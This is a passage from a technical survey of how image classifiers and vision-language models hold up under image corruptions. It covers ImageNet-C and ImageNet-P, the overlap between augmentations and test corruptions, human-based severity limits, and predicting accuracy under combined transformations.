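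| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, while the relative score rose from 100 to 105. Converted back into plain error rates, the published scores average about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50 across all 75 variants. Corruption added about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed.

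That conclusion depends on subtracting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy. AlexNet was right on only 11% of images with Gaussian noise, so its accuracy could not have fallen much further. Measured as a proportion instead, AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 about 51%, which looks like real progress. Even so, ResNet-50 misclassified most of the corrupted images, despite classifying three quarters of the clean ones correctly.

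For the older designs, a tester could have predicted most of the ranking from clean error alone, but the exceptions are more useful. VGG-19 with batch normalization and DenseNet-121 differ by 0.2 points on clean images but by 8 points in mCE. SqueezeNet, a very small network, does slightly better than AlexNet on clean images, but its scores imply that it got 81% of the JPEG-compressed images wrong, against 61% for AlexNet. This weakness to JPEG compression is repeatable, and a tester could not have found it from the clean scores.

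Testing on 15 corruptions also exposes fixes that help with some corruptions but worsen results on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned the images with a noise-removal program before passing them to ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The program helped with noise but smoothed away fine detail in images with other corruptions. A program that evens out local contrast lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5.

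### ImageNet-P and flip probability

The same work introduced ImageNet-P, which measures steadiness under much smaller changes. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames that begins with a clean photograph and alters it slightly at each step, for instance by sliding it one pixel to the left. There are ten kinds of sequence. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different predictions:

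$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x_j^{(i)}) \neq C(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$$

This is one minus consistency, except that each frame is compared with the previous frame instead of the seed. The frames in noise sequences don't build on one another, so each is compared with the clean photograph.

When the photograph gradually changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The published scores imply that ResNet-50's prediction changed about 4.8% of the time when the photograph slid by one pixel, close to the 5.5% that Shifman and Weiss later measured for random one-pixel shifts.

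Networks can rank differently on steadiness and corruption error. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a lower average flip rate (67% of AlexNet's rate against 73%). A tester who wants stable answers on video could reasonably choose a different network from a tester who wants correct answers in bad weather.

### When the training images resemble the test images

Researchers can get a good score on ImageNet-C by training on its corruptions, so the 2018 version of the benchmark ruled out training on any of the 75. In the 2019 version, such training is discouraged rather than banned, and researchers are asked to state whether they did it. Both versions allow training on other distortions and include four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) for tuning a method before the main test.

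The rule exists because a network can learn to handle one corruption without learning to handle corruption in general. For example, *MNIST-C* (2019), a corrupted version of the MNIST handwritten digits, raised the error rates of convolutional networks tenfold, and training on all but one of its corruptions barely helped with the one left out.

Training can prepare a classifier for a test corruption even when that exact corruption is kept out of the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on different augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations contained. Augmentations that moved the image helped a great deal, while those that changed its colours made no difference. The training program laid several altered copies of each picture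 over one another, and overlapping shifted copies look like motion blur.

To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represented each transformation by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. Write $f(a)$ for the change caused by an augmentation $a$, and $\bar{f}_c$ for the average change caused by corruption $c$. The distance between a training recipe and the corruption is then

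$$d = \min_{a} \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \rVert$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random samples from the recipe. They used the closest sample rather than the average because a network needs few examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained networks with 512 recipes, one for every subset of nine common transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though not for brightness, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so recipes closer to the corruption generally gave lower error.

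If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new ones, including warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found the new set as hard as the old one. The table gives error rates, averaged over each set:

| Augmentation used in training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
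|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, gives an improvement of 8.9 points on ImageNet-C, and Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise in square patches, gives 8.8. On the new corruptions, the improvements fall to 5.3 points for AugMix and 1.1 for Patch Gaussian. Patch Gaussian mostly trains the network to handle noise, and ImageNet-C contains a lot of noise. Even the benchmark's glass blur behaves like noise, because it scatters pixels at random by swapping them.

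Mintun and colleagues checked five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as design or more training data. Two did slightly worse on the new set and three did better, so the pattern isn't just a result of the new set being harder for any good network. But the new corruptions were chosen for being unlike the old ones, so the loss on a typical unfamiliar corruption may be smaller.

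Testing robustness requires a held-out set of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues point out that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C cannot serve as this set because they are too similar to the other 15. The choice of corruptions can also change the result. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been barely better than ordinary training.

Augmentation remains the main way to improve these scores, but some researchers now look for the weakness inside the network. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) found that features that stay stable under Gaussian noise and fog are rarer in the deeper layers. Damaged pixels therefore affect these layers, which represent whole objects, more than the earlier ones.

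### Vision foundation models

Most of the networks above were trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset. A vision foundation model is trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and produces a general representation that other programs can use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI's CLIP family and two versions of DINOv2. They used nine alterations adapted from ImageNet-C, each at five evenly spaced strengths, and measured classification accuracy for one model from each family. One of their datasets, Food101, contains photographs of 101 dishes.

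| Accuracy | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

Across the nine alterations, CLIP lost an average of 4.5 points on ImageNet and DINOv2 lost 1.9. DINOv2 had a final layer trained on labelled pictures, while CLIP matched each picture to the class names without such training, so the comparison is between classification methods as well as networks.

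Frost raises DINOv2's error on food images from 5.9% to 15.0%, although the network appears almost unaffected by corruption on ImageNet. A good result on corrupted ImageNet pictures is therefore weak evidence of robustness on other subjects, even for the same network and the same frost program.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each alteration moved the representation, which requires no labels. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this movement grew, so a tester could fit a line on labelled pictures and use it to estimate the drop in accuracy on unlabelled ones. Representations were steadier in the larger DINOv2 model than in the smaller one, but generally less steady in the larger CLIP models.

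CLIP can score far lower on ImageNet-C itself. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP over the 15 corruptions, with 55.0% on brightness and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. The paper's method, which adjusts the classifier during use, raised the average only to 26.3%. CLIP lost just 2.4 points on Liu and colleagues' version of Gaussian noise. A corruption score is hard to interpret without knowing the severity of the corruption and the exact version of the model.

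### Vision-language models

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran corruption tests on 11 open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 49 alterations, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. One of their two question sets was a sample of 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which covers general understanding of pictures.

They computed a mean corruption error in the same way as Hendrycks and Dietterich, with Gemma-3-12B in the place of AlexNet. The table sets it beside each model's error on unaltered pictures, expressed as a percentage of Gemma's error:

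| Model | Error on unaltered pictures | Same, relative to Gemma | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 9.3% | 63 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.8% | 67 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.9% | 74 | 81.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 11.6% | 79 | 78.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 13.4% | 91 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7% | 100 | 100.0 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so for most of these models the average over 49 alterations adds almost no information beyond the ordinary score. The largest exception is InternVL3.5-8B, which beats Molmo2-8B on unaltered pictures but loses to it on altered ones. The average adds so little because most of the alterations are harmless. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the mild settings lower the score by at most one point.

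Individual corruptions affected some models more than others. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1, while strong pixelation lowered the InternVL models' accuracy by 13.0 points and the Qwen models' by 6.1. The worst setting for most models was a strong change to the picture's resolution, which lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

How bad a picture looked to a person did not reliably predict how much the models' scores fell. Mild glass blur lowered the nine main models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than the stronger versions. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models split a picture into patches, and swapping or stretching pixels disturbs the contents of a patch more than darkening does. They didn't test this explanation directly.

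A corruption test also needs questions that depend on the picture, because corrupting a picture has little effect on a model that barely uses it. Removing the picture lowered the models' scores by an average of 47 points on MMBench, but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional exam questions. One of the Qwen models did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted pictures than with clean ones.

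*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities. From 4,000 questions, it kept the 849 on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. This selection makes the accuracy losses larger than they would be on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean pictures, 66.7%, and also the largest loss, 11.5 points. Falcon2 started at 44.1% and lost 4.0 points.

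Like AlexNet, Falcon2 was the weaker model and had less accuracy to lose. But here the weaker model also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 91% compared with 83% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL was still much more accurate on corrupted pictures, so most users would be better off with it.

Across all the models, corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12.0% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 4.8%. Average accuracy therefore fell by about 7 points, although 16.8% of answers changed between right and wrong. Sui and colleagues found that stronger corruption improved the results on some questions the models had first got wrong, but they attributed this to instability rather than better recognition.

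### Whether ImageNet-C is still a hard test

ImageNet contains few noisy or foggy photographs, so the networks of 2019 had little training on images like those in ImageNet-C, but such pictures are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images used for training, and easily found pictures that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. Mintun's problem therefore recurs on a larger scale, because web training data probably includes the test corruptions even if nobody put them there on purpose.

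Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C with six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph from small tiles that are themselves pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The team compared 58 models on both sets, with the classes in each merged into 16 broad ones such as "dog" and "boat". The better models had similar scores on ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on the new set.

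One large network, trained on two billion web images and then on ImageNet, got 99.8% of unaltered pictures right but averaged 57% over the six distortions. After training on the distortions, it averaged 88%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the object. But the network may have used clues that a person would not. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants on most of the distortions.

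The new set is a better test of how a model handles unfamiliar images, but it is less useful for choosing a classifier for a foggy road, where images made of bent lines won't occur. ImageNet-C is more relevant there, even if the model was trained on images of fog, provided that the benchmark's artificial fog represents real fog well.

ImageNet-C can also still reveal differences between strong models when all 1,000 classes are used. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes Meta's successor to DINOv2, compared several large models by training a single final layer on each. DINOv3 had the best ImageNet-C result, but a rival model called PE was slightly ahead on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two sets of difficult real photographs.

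None of these studies includes the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both long superseded. Li and colleagues tested them on part of their new set, which was still difficult for both models.

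## How strong an alteration may be: a study with 2,000 people

A test is unfair if the alteration hides the object, as ImageNet-C's highest severity often does, but weak if the alteration is too slight to notice. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) looked for a fair upper limit by measuring when people start to make mistakes. Their rule was that a change that does not affect people's answers should not affect the classifier's either, and they wanted a program to be able to check this before a vision system goes into a self-driving car.

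### A score for visible change

Severity settings are a poor way to limit how strong an alteration may be. The same brightness setting makes a dark photograph clearer and washes out a bright one, and frost and blur settings have no common unit. Averaging the squared differences between pixel values does not help much, because the result poorly reflects how different two pictures look.

Hu and colleagues turned to research on image quality, where, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out, equal steps in severity are meant to look equally large to a viewer. They used two existing measures. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when a person could not notice the change. Visual information fidelity (VIF) splits both pictures into layers of coarse and fine detail and estimates how much information about the scene a viewer can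 get from each:

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\text{information available from the altered picture}}{\text{information available from the original}}$$

A VIF of 0 means that the alteration destroyed all the information. The value can also exceed 1, and *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014), a survey of such measures, gives the example of raising a picture's contrast without distorting it. The visual-change score combines the two measures:

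$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR} = \infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF} > 1 \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Changes that are invisible or improve the picture score 0, and changes that leave nothing visible score 1. One photograph of a car scored 0.507 after brightening and 0.985 after defocusing.

VIF treats every alteration as a mixture of fading and added noise. This works for blur, frost and colour changes, but not for rotations or shifts, so the method cannot set a limit for the 775-variant grid.

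### What people recognised in a fifth of a second

Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a software library for altering images. They compared these with a checklist of hazards for computer vision and found that 45 could imitate a real hazard, such as a badly focused camera. Of those, 31 could produce a continuous range of strengths. They kept one for each hazard, which left eight.

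The study used 1,000 variants of ImageNet photographs for each of the eight transformations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a network fairer, since people can often work out an unclear picture if they keep looking. Five people judged each picture, giving 40,000 answers on variants and 40,000 on the unaltered originals. A smaller experiment repeated this for four transformations of CIFAR-10 images.

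Hu and colleagues then sorted the variants by visual change, smoothed the results, and placed the limit where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the seeds. They set a separate limit for consistency in the same way.

| Transformation | Accuracy limit, ImageNet | Consistency limit, ImageNet | Accuracy limit, CIFAR-10 | Consistency limit, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
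| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People recognised cars in ImageNet photographs about as well as before until the visual change from frost reached 0.84. ResNet-50 misclassified the defocused car that scored 0.985, but that score is just above the limit for blur, so the error would not count against the network.

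The limits differ a great deal between transformations. People tolerated twice as much visual change from blur as from colour jitter before they started to have trouble recognising pictures, so the visual change score doesn't measure how hard a picture is to recognise. It puts different alterations on one scale of picture quality, but only an experiment with people can show where on that scale recognition fails for each alteration.

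The consistency limits are harder to interpret. Under contrast changes, people's answers became inconsistent at 0.28, but their accuracy did not drop until 0.77. Under frost, accuracy dropped first. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so consistency here compares one person's answer on the seed with another person's answer on the variant. Ordinary disagreement between people therefore counts as inconsistency, which probably makes these limits less reliable than the ones for accuracy.

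Hu and colleagues recalculated the curves from random samples of 60% of the images and found no significant difference, which supports using the limits for other ImageNet photographs. The limits do not apply to a different dataset. For JPEG compression, the limit is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures already look blurred.

### Keeping accuracy and keeping predictions

The limits lead to two requirements. Let $A_0$ be a classifier's accuracy on the seeds and $A(t)$ its accuracy on variants with a visual change of at most $t$. With $t_c$ as the accuracy limit for people, the accuracy-keeping requirement is

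$$A(t_c) \geq A_0$$

For the prediction-keeping requirement, let $K(t)$ be the classifier's consistency on the same variants. Demanding 100% would be unrealistic, so Hu and colleagues compare the whole human range, up to the consistency limit $t_p$, with variants that have hardly changed:

$$K(t_p) \geq K(\varepsilon)$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is set so that only the 5% of variants with the smallest visual change fall below it. Like consistency, this requirement can be checked without labels.

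To test a classifier, their program draws 200 batches of 50 seeds, alters each picture at a random strength within the human range, and subtracts the result from the required value. A positive gap means that the classifier fell short. Because the gap is only an estimate, the classifier passes only if the program can be 95% confident that the true gap is zero or less:

$$\text{gap} + 1.645 \times \text{standard error} \leq 0$$

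### Comparison with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The preset severities of the two benchmarks match the human ranges poorly. ImageNet-C covers only part of the range for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, and goes beyond it for brightness. CIFAR-10-C covers only part of the range for contrast and JPEG compression, and goes beyond it for brightness and frost. Within the range, the benchmark images cluster at some levels of visual change and are missing at others.

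Hu and colleagues ranked 13 classifiers by benchmark accuracy and again by how far they fell short of the requirements. None of the 13 passed. Several places changed, and their main example is RLAT, a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small changes designed to confuse it. These are the results for JPEG compression:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy in the human range | Predictions kept |
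|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAT | 99.1% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| RLAT with AugMix | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 99.0% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| AugMix, ResNeXt design | 98.9% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| AugMix, wide residual network | 98.9% | 99.4% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| AugMix without consistency penalty | 98.7% | 99.5% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

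RLAT comes first on the benchmark. Hu and colleagues write that their method places it at the bottom under JPEG compression, but in their results it ranks fifth of seven on keeping its accuracy and first on predictions.

Those two results also conflict. Both requirements use the same limit, 0.60, and accuracy cannot fall by 4.8 points if only 2.3% of the answers change. For RLAT with AugMix, 6.4% of the answers changed but accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, even though it got just 0.6% of the seeds wrong and so very few of the changes can have been corrections. Unless the two requirements were checked on very different images, at least one set of figures is wrong. The figures would fit much better if the two networks' consistency results were swapped.

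Another of the paper's examples is weak because the scores it compares are so close. Under Gaussian noise, a large ResNeXt network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment ranks first on the benchmark but fifth of six on keeping its predictions. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistency. Yet the network kept 99.7% of its predictions, more than the other five did. It ranks low because its score on the barely altered images was even higher, at 99.8%. If those images are 5% of the 10,000 test images, or 500, one changed answer moves that score by 0.2 points, which is more than the 0.12 points between first and fifth place.

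The difference between the columns of the JPEG table is the more convincing result. All seven networks lose 2 to 6 points of accuracy at strengths that people tolerate, while six of them score close to 99% on CIFAR-10-C. The benchmark evidently contains too little of the stronger compression that people still tolerate.

### How much the gaps prove

On ImageNet the gaps are far smaller. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of the seeds and 99.08% of the noisy variants, a gap of 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61 points. The true effect of the noise could plausibly be anything from a 0.7-point gain in accuracy to a 1.6-point loss.

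ResNet-50 fails the requirement because the program cannot rule out a loss of accuracy, not because it found one. With that standard error, ResNet-50 could have passed only if its accuracy were at least 1.0 point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which would require an impossible 100.5%. So the fact that no classifier passed is weak evidence that they all have a defect.

People had an easier standard to meet than classifiers. The limit for people is the point where their accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount, so they can do slightly worse and still count as tolerating the alteration, but a classifier's accuracy must not drop at all. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by less than one standard error under noise, which would not have counted as a drop under the rule for people.

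The choice of task also hides most errors. ResNet-50's error on clean photographs is about 24% with 1,000 classes but under 1% here, because the task is only to say whether the picture shows a car, so confusing two breeds of dog or a sports car with a convertible does not count as an error. Across the four transformations that Hu and colleagues compared on ImageNet, every accuracy gap was between 0.1 and 0.6 points. A test with many classes could reveal more failures, but the human limits would have to be measured again, since people might tell a car from a dog at a severity where they could not tell two dogs apart.

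The CIFAR-10 results give better evidence of defects that held-out images miss. RLAT and RLAT with AugMix both had an accuracy of 99.36% on the seeds in the contrast test. Within the human range for contrast, accuracy fell to 91.3% for RLAT and 97.1% for RLAT with AugMix. The ordinary benchmark also shows a difference, but a smaller one (95.5% against 97.9%).

### Later tests based on human performance

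The same group soon moved beyond cars. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions, with 16 classes to choose from. They replaced the single limit with a curve of accuracy at every level of visual change $v$ from 0 to 1. If $s_h(v)$ is the curve for people and $s_m(v)$ the curve for a network, the share of human performance that the network matches is

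$$H = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\ s_h(v)-s_m(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h(v)\,dv}$$

If people average 80% accuracy and a network trails them by 20 percentage points at every alteration strength, $H$ is 0.75. A network cannot make up for trailing people at one strength by beating them at another, because the formula does not count any lead it has.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57 on glass blur. After further training on about 12,000 images that included such alterations, it scored 0.77. None of the 21 networks reached 1 under Gaussian noise, but the best three, including a large DINOv2 model, did better than people once the visual change passed 0.85.

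Shen and colleagues also measured how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers. Coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. The benchmark has almost no images with Gaussian noise below 0.5, and some networks changed rank when the test included milder noise. But unlike the human limits of 2022, the new score gives full weight to the top of the scale, where people recognise very little.

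People's accuracy fell in much the same way under four kinds of noise, and the five kinds of blur also had similar effects to one another. One experiment could therefore supply the human accuracy curve for a whole group and make human testing cheaper. The networks still need separate tests, because they handled heavy uniform noise better than heavy Gaussian noise.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dropped picture quality altogether and used people's accuracy as the scale. They reused an older set of laboratory results, which *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) puts at 85,120 answers from 90 people. For each distortion at each strength, they converted accuracy $p$ into $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and measured how far the average had moved from the one for undistorted pictures:

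$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

Here $\bar{l}$ is the average converted accuracy and $s$ is its standard deviation across people on undistorted pictures. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and $s$ is 0.5, the score is −2.7, whether blur or low contrast caused the drop.

In 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength, people did not do measurably better than guessing among the 16 classes. Xu and colleagues left these combinations out when they compared models, but a benchmark that averages over every severity would include them. However, only four people were tested on each combination, so the individual scores are rough.

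Difficulty also affected which models behaved most like people. Convolutional networks made more humanlike mistakes than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but vision transformers did under strong distortion. Models trained on both pictures and text matched people well in both cases, but none matched people as closely as people matched one another.

Networks that resist small pixel changes still agree with people less often than people agree with each other. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to classify generated pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed. Seventeen other robust networks matched an individual person's choice 67% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time. The researchers designed the pictures to provoke disagreement, so the difference is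 probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

The classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested are now old, and altering an image affects newer ones much less. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compares ten networks with people on corrupted pictures. Four older convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, were far less robust than most of the modern ones, two of which lost hardly any accuracy.

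Li and colleagues set the top severity of each LAION-C distortion so that either people or an ordinary vision transformer could only guess. Even with 2.5 seconds per picture, the best person did far worse than the best model on photographs covered with stickers or geometric shapes. A classifier should therefore handle at least the alterations that people can, but a test limited to those alterations cannot show which of two very strong models is better.

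Many testers still choose severities without measuring recognition. For *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth, people looked at three strengths of each corruption and picked the one that seemed reasonable. They agreed 87% of the time, but they were judging how the images looked rather than what people could recognise in them. De Silva and colleagues tested each technique at a single severity and used a vision-language model to assess realism. They warn that their ranking of the techniques could change at milder or stronger settings.

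## Choosing and combining transformations

A car camera on a wet night records darkness, rain and motion blur in the same picture. ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately, and *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot show what happens when several occur together. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane-detection model that handles fog and motion blur separately but fails when both are present. Testers don't have time to try every combination, so they have to choose which alterations to use and which to combine.

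### Predicting three transformations from two

Take three transformations, each at one of six severities from 0 (unaltered) to 5. That makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings:

| Transformations applied | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Two | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 |
| Three | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |

Testing all 216 settings on 10,000 pictures takes 2.16 million model runs. Counting different orders of the transformations separately raises the number of settings to 916. Order can matter because rotating a noisy picture blends neighbouring pixels and softens the specks, while noise added after the rotation stays sharp. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) therefore applied noise and rotation to CIFAR-10 pictures in both orders. Arif and colleagues ignored order and used only the 216 settings.

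Their program, TestifAI, runs only the 91 settings with at most two transformations and predicts the classifier's accuracy on the other 125 with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort cases by yes-or-no questions such as "is the blur above 2?". Each training example consists of the three severities and whether the classifier got one picture right, but not the picture itself. For a new setting, each tree finds the matching group of training examples, and the forest averages the shares of right answers in those groups.

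To check the predictions, Arif and colleagues ran all 216 settings on five tasks, one of which used text instead of pictures:

| Task | Test items | Accuracy, unaltered | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 94.7% | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression |
| Objects in driving scenes | 1,000 | 82.2% | shift, scale, contrast |
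| German traffic signs | 12,630 | 97.6% | darkening, video transmission errors, Gaussian blur |
| Pairs of written questions | 1,000 | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions |

They report an error of under 7% for accuracy averaged over many settings, with 60 to 80% fewer model runs. Skipping the 125 three-way settings saves 58% of the runs by itself. Stopping a test early, once accuracy has settled from one batch of 100 items to the next, raised the saving to as much as 83%. The method saves more as the number of transformations grows. With four, only 171 of the 1,296 settings involve two or fewer transformations, and the average error was similar.

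The error is larger for strong combinations, reaching 10.9 percentage points on the worst task over the 27 settings with all three severities at 3 or above. This is probably because this kind of forest averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest one there. If three strong alterations lower accuracy more than any two, the forest will overestimate accuracy. The paper does not make clear whether its errors are overestimates or underestimates, because it defines error as predicted minus true accuracy but describes positive errors as underestimates.

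Predictions for single settings are also less certain than the averages. Over 90% of the 216 estimates were within 10 points of the truth, but the 216 include 91 settings that the forest had trained on. If all the larger errors fell on the other 125, up to one in six of those predictions could be off by more than 10 points. Arif and colleagues also tuned the forest on some true results for three transformations, and a tester hoping to skip those tests would not have such results.

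Even so, for the same number of tests, a forest trained on single transformations and pairs made smaller errors than one trained on settings drawn at random from the whole range. On these tasks, then, three-way combinations seldom behaved very differently from what singles and pairs would suggest, and a tester who can run only a limited number of tests would probably learn more from additional pairs. But a forest trained only on singles and pairs cannot predict a defect that appears only when three conditions coincide, so Arif and colleagues advise running a few three-way tests where such a defect seems likely.

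Several alterations together can also make a picture unrecognisable. TestifAI does not exclude such pictures, but it can predict their kernel inception distance, a realism score that compares a network's internal features for altered and ordinary pictures and rises as they differ more. In one example, two altered versions of a picture had the same total severity of 10. The version with four transformations scored 0.043 and looked acceptable, while the one with three scored 0.088 and probably did not. However, among other pictures with equal scores, a person could identify the object in some but not in others, so the score is only a rough filter.

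### Why accuracies do not simply multiply

Arif and colleagues also describe a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy under combined transformations from tests of each transformation alone. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of pictures right under one transformation, 80% under a second and 70% under a third. If the transformations act independently, its accuracy should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

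This rule counts the classifier's ordinary mistakes once for every transformation. Imagine three alterations so slight that they change no answers at all. The driving model would still get 82.2% right with all three applied, but the rule predicts 0.822³, or 55.5%. Dividing by the accuracy on unaltered pictures, $r_0$, removes the repeated counting:

$$r_{ABC} = r_0 \cdot \frac{r_A}{r_0} \cdot \frac{r_B}{r_0} \cdot \frac{r_C}{r_0}$$

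Here $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ are the accuracies under each transformation alone. If the classifier in the example gets 95% of unaltered pictures right, the prediction rises from 50.4% to 55.8%.

The corrected rule still assumes that failures under different transformations are unrelated. Suppose 10% of pictures fail under one transformation, 20% under a second and 30% under a third, and a picture fails under a combination exactly when it fails under at least one of its parts. If the 10% are among the 20%, and the 20% are among the 30%, accuracy under all three combined is 70%. If no picture fails under more than one transformation, it is 40%.

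Failures under different transformations tend to fall on the same images, so multiplying the separate accuracies tends to underestimate accuracy under all of them. Engstrom and colleagues found that failures under rotation and shift cluster on particular photographs, and a blurred object on a cluttered background is likely to be hard to classify in fog as well. Suppose 80% of images never fail, while each of the other 20% has a 50% chance of failing under each of three transformations, independently. Accuracy is 90% under each transformation alone, and multiplying the three accuracies gives 72.9%. The true accuracy under all three is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³, or 82.5%.

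The transformations do not interact, though a tester could read this gap as evidence that they do. Missing a real interaction is more dangerous. If the combination did cause extra failures that lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 72.9%, the result would match the product exactly and the transformations would look independent.

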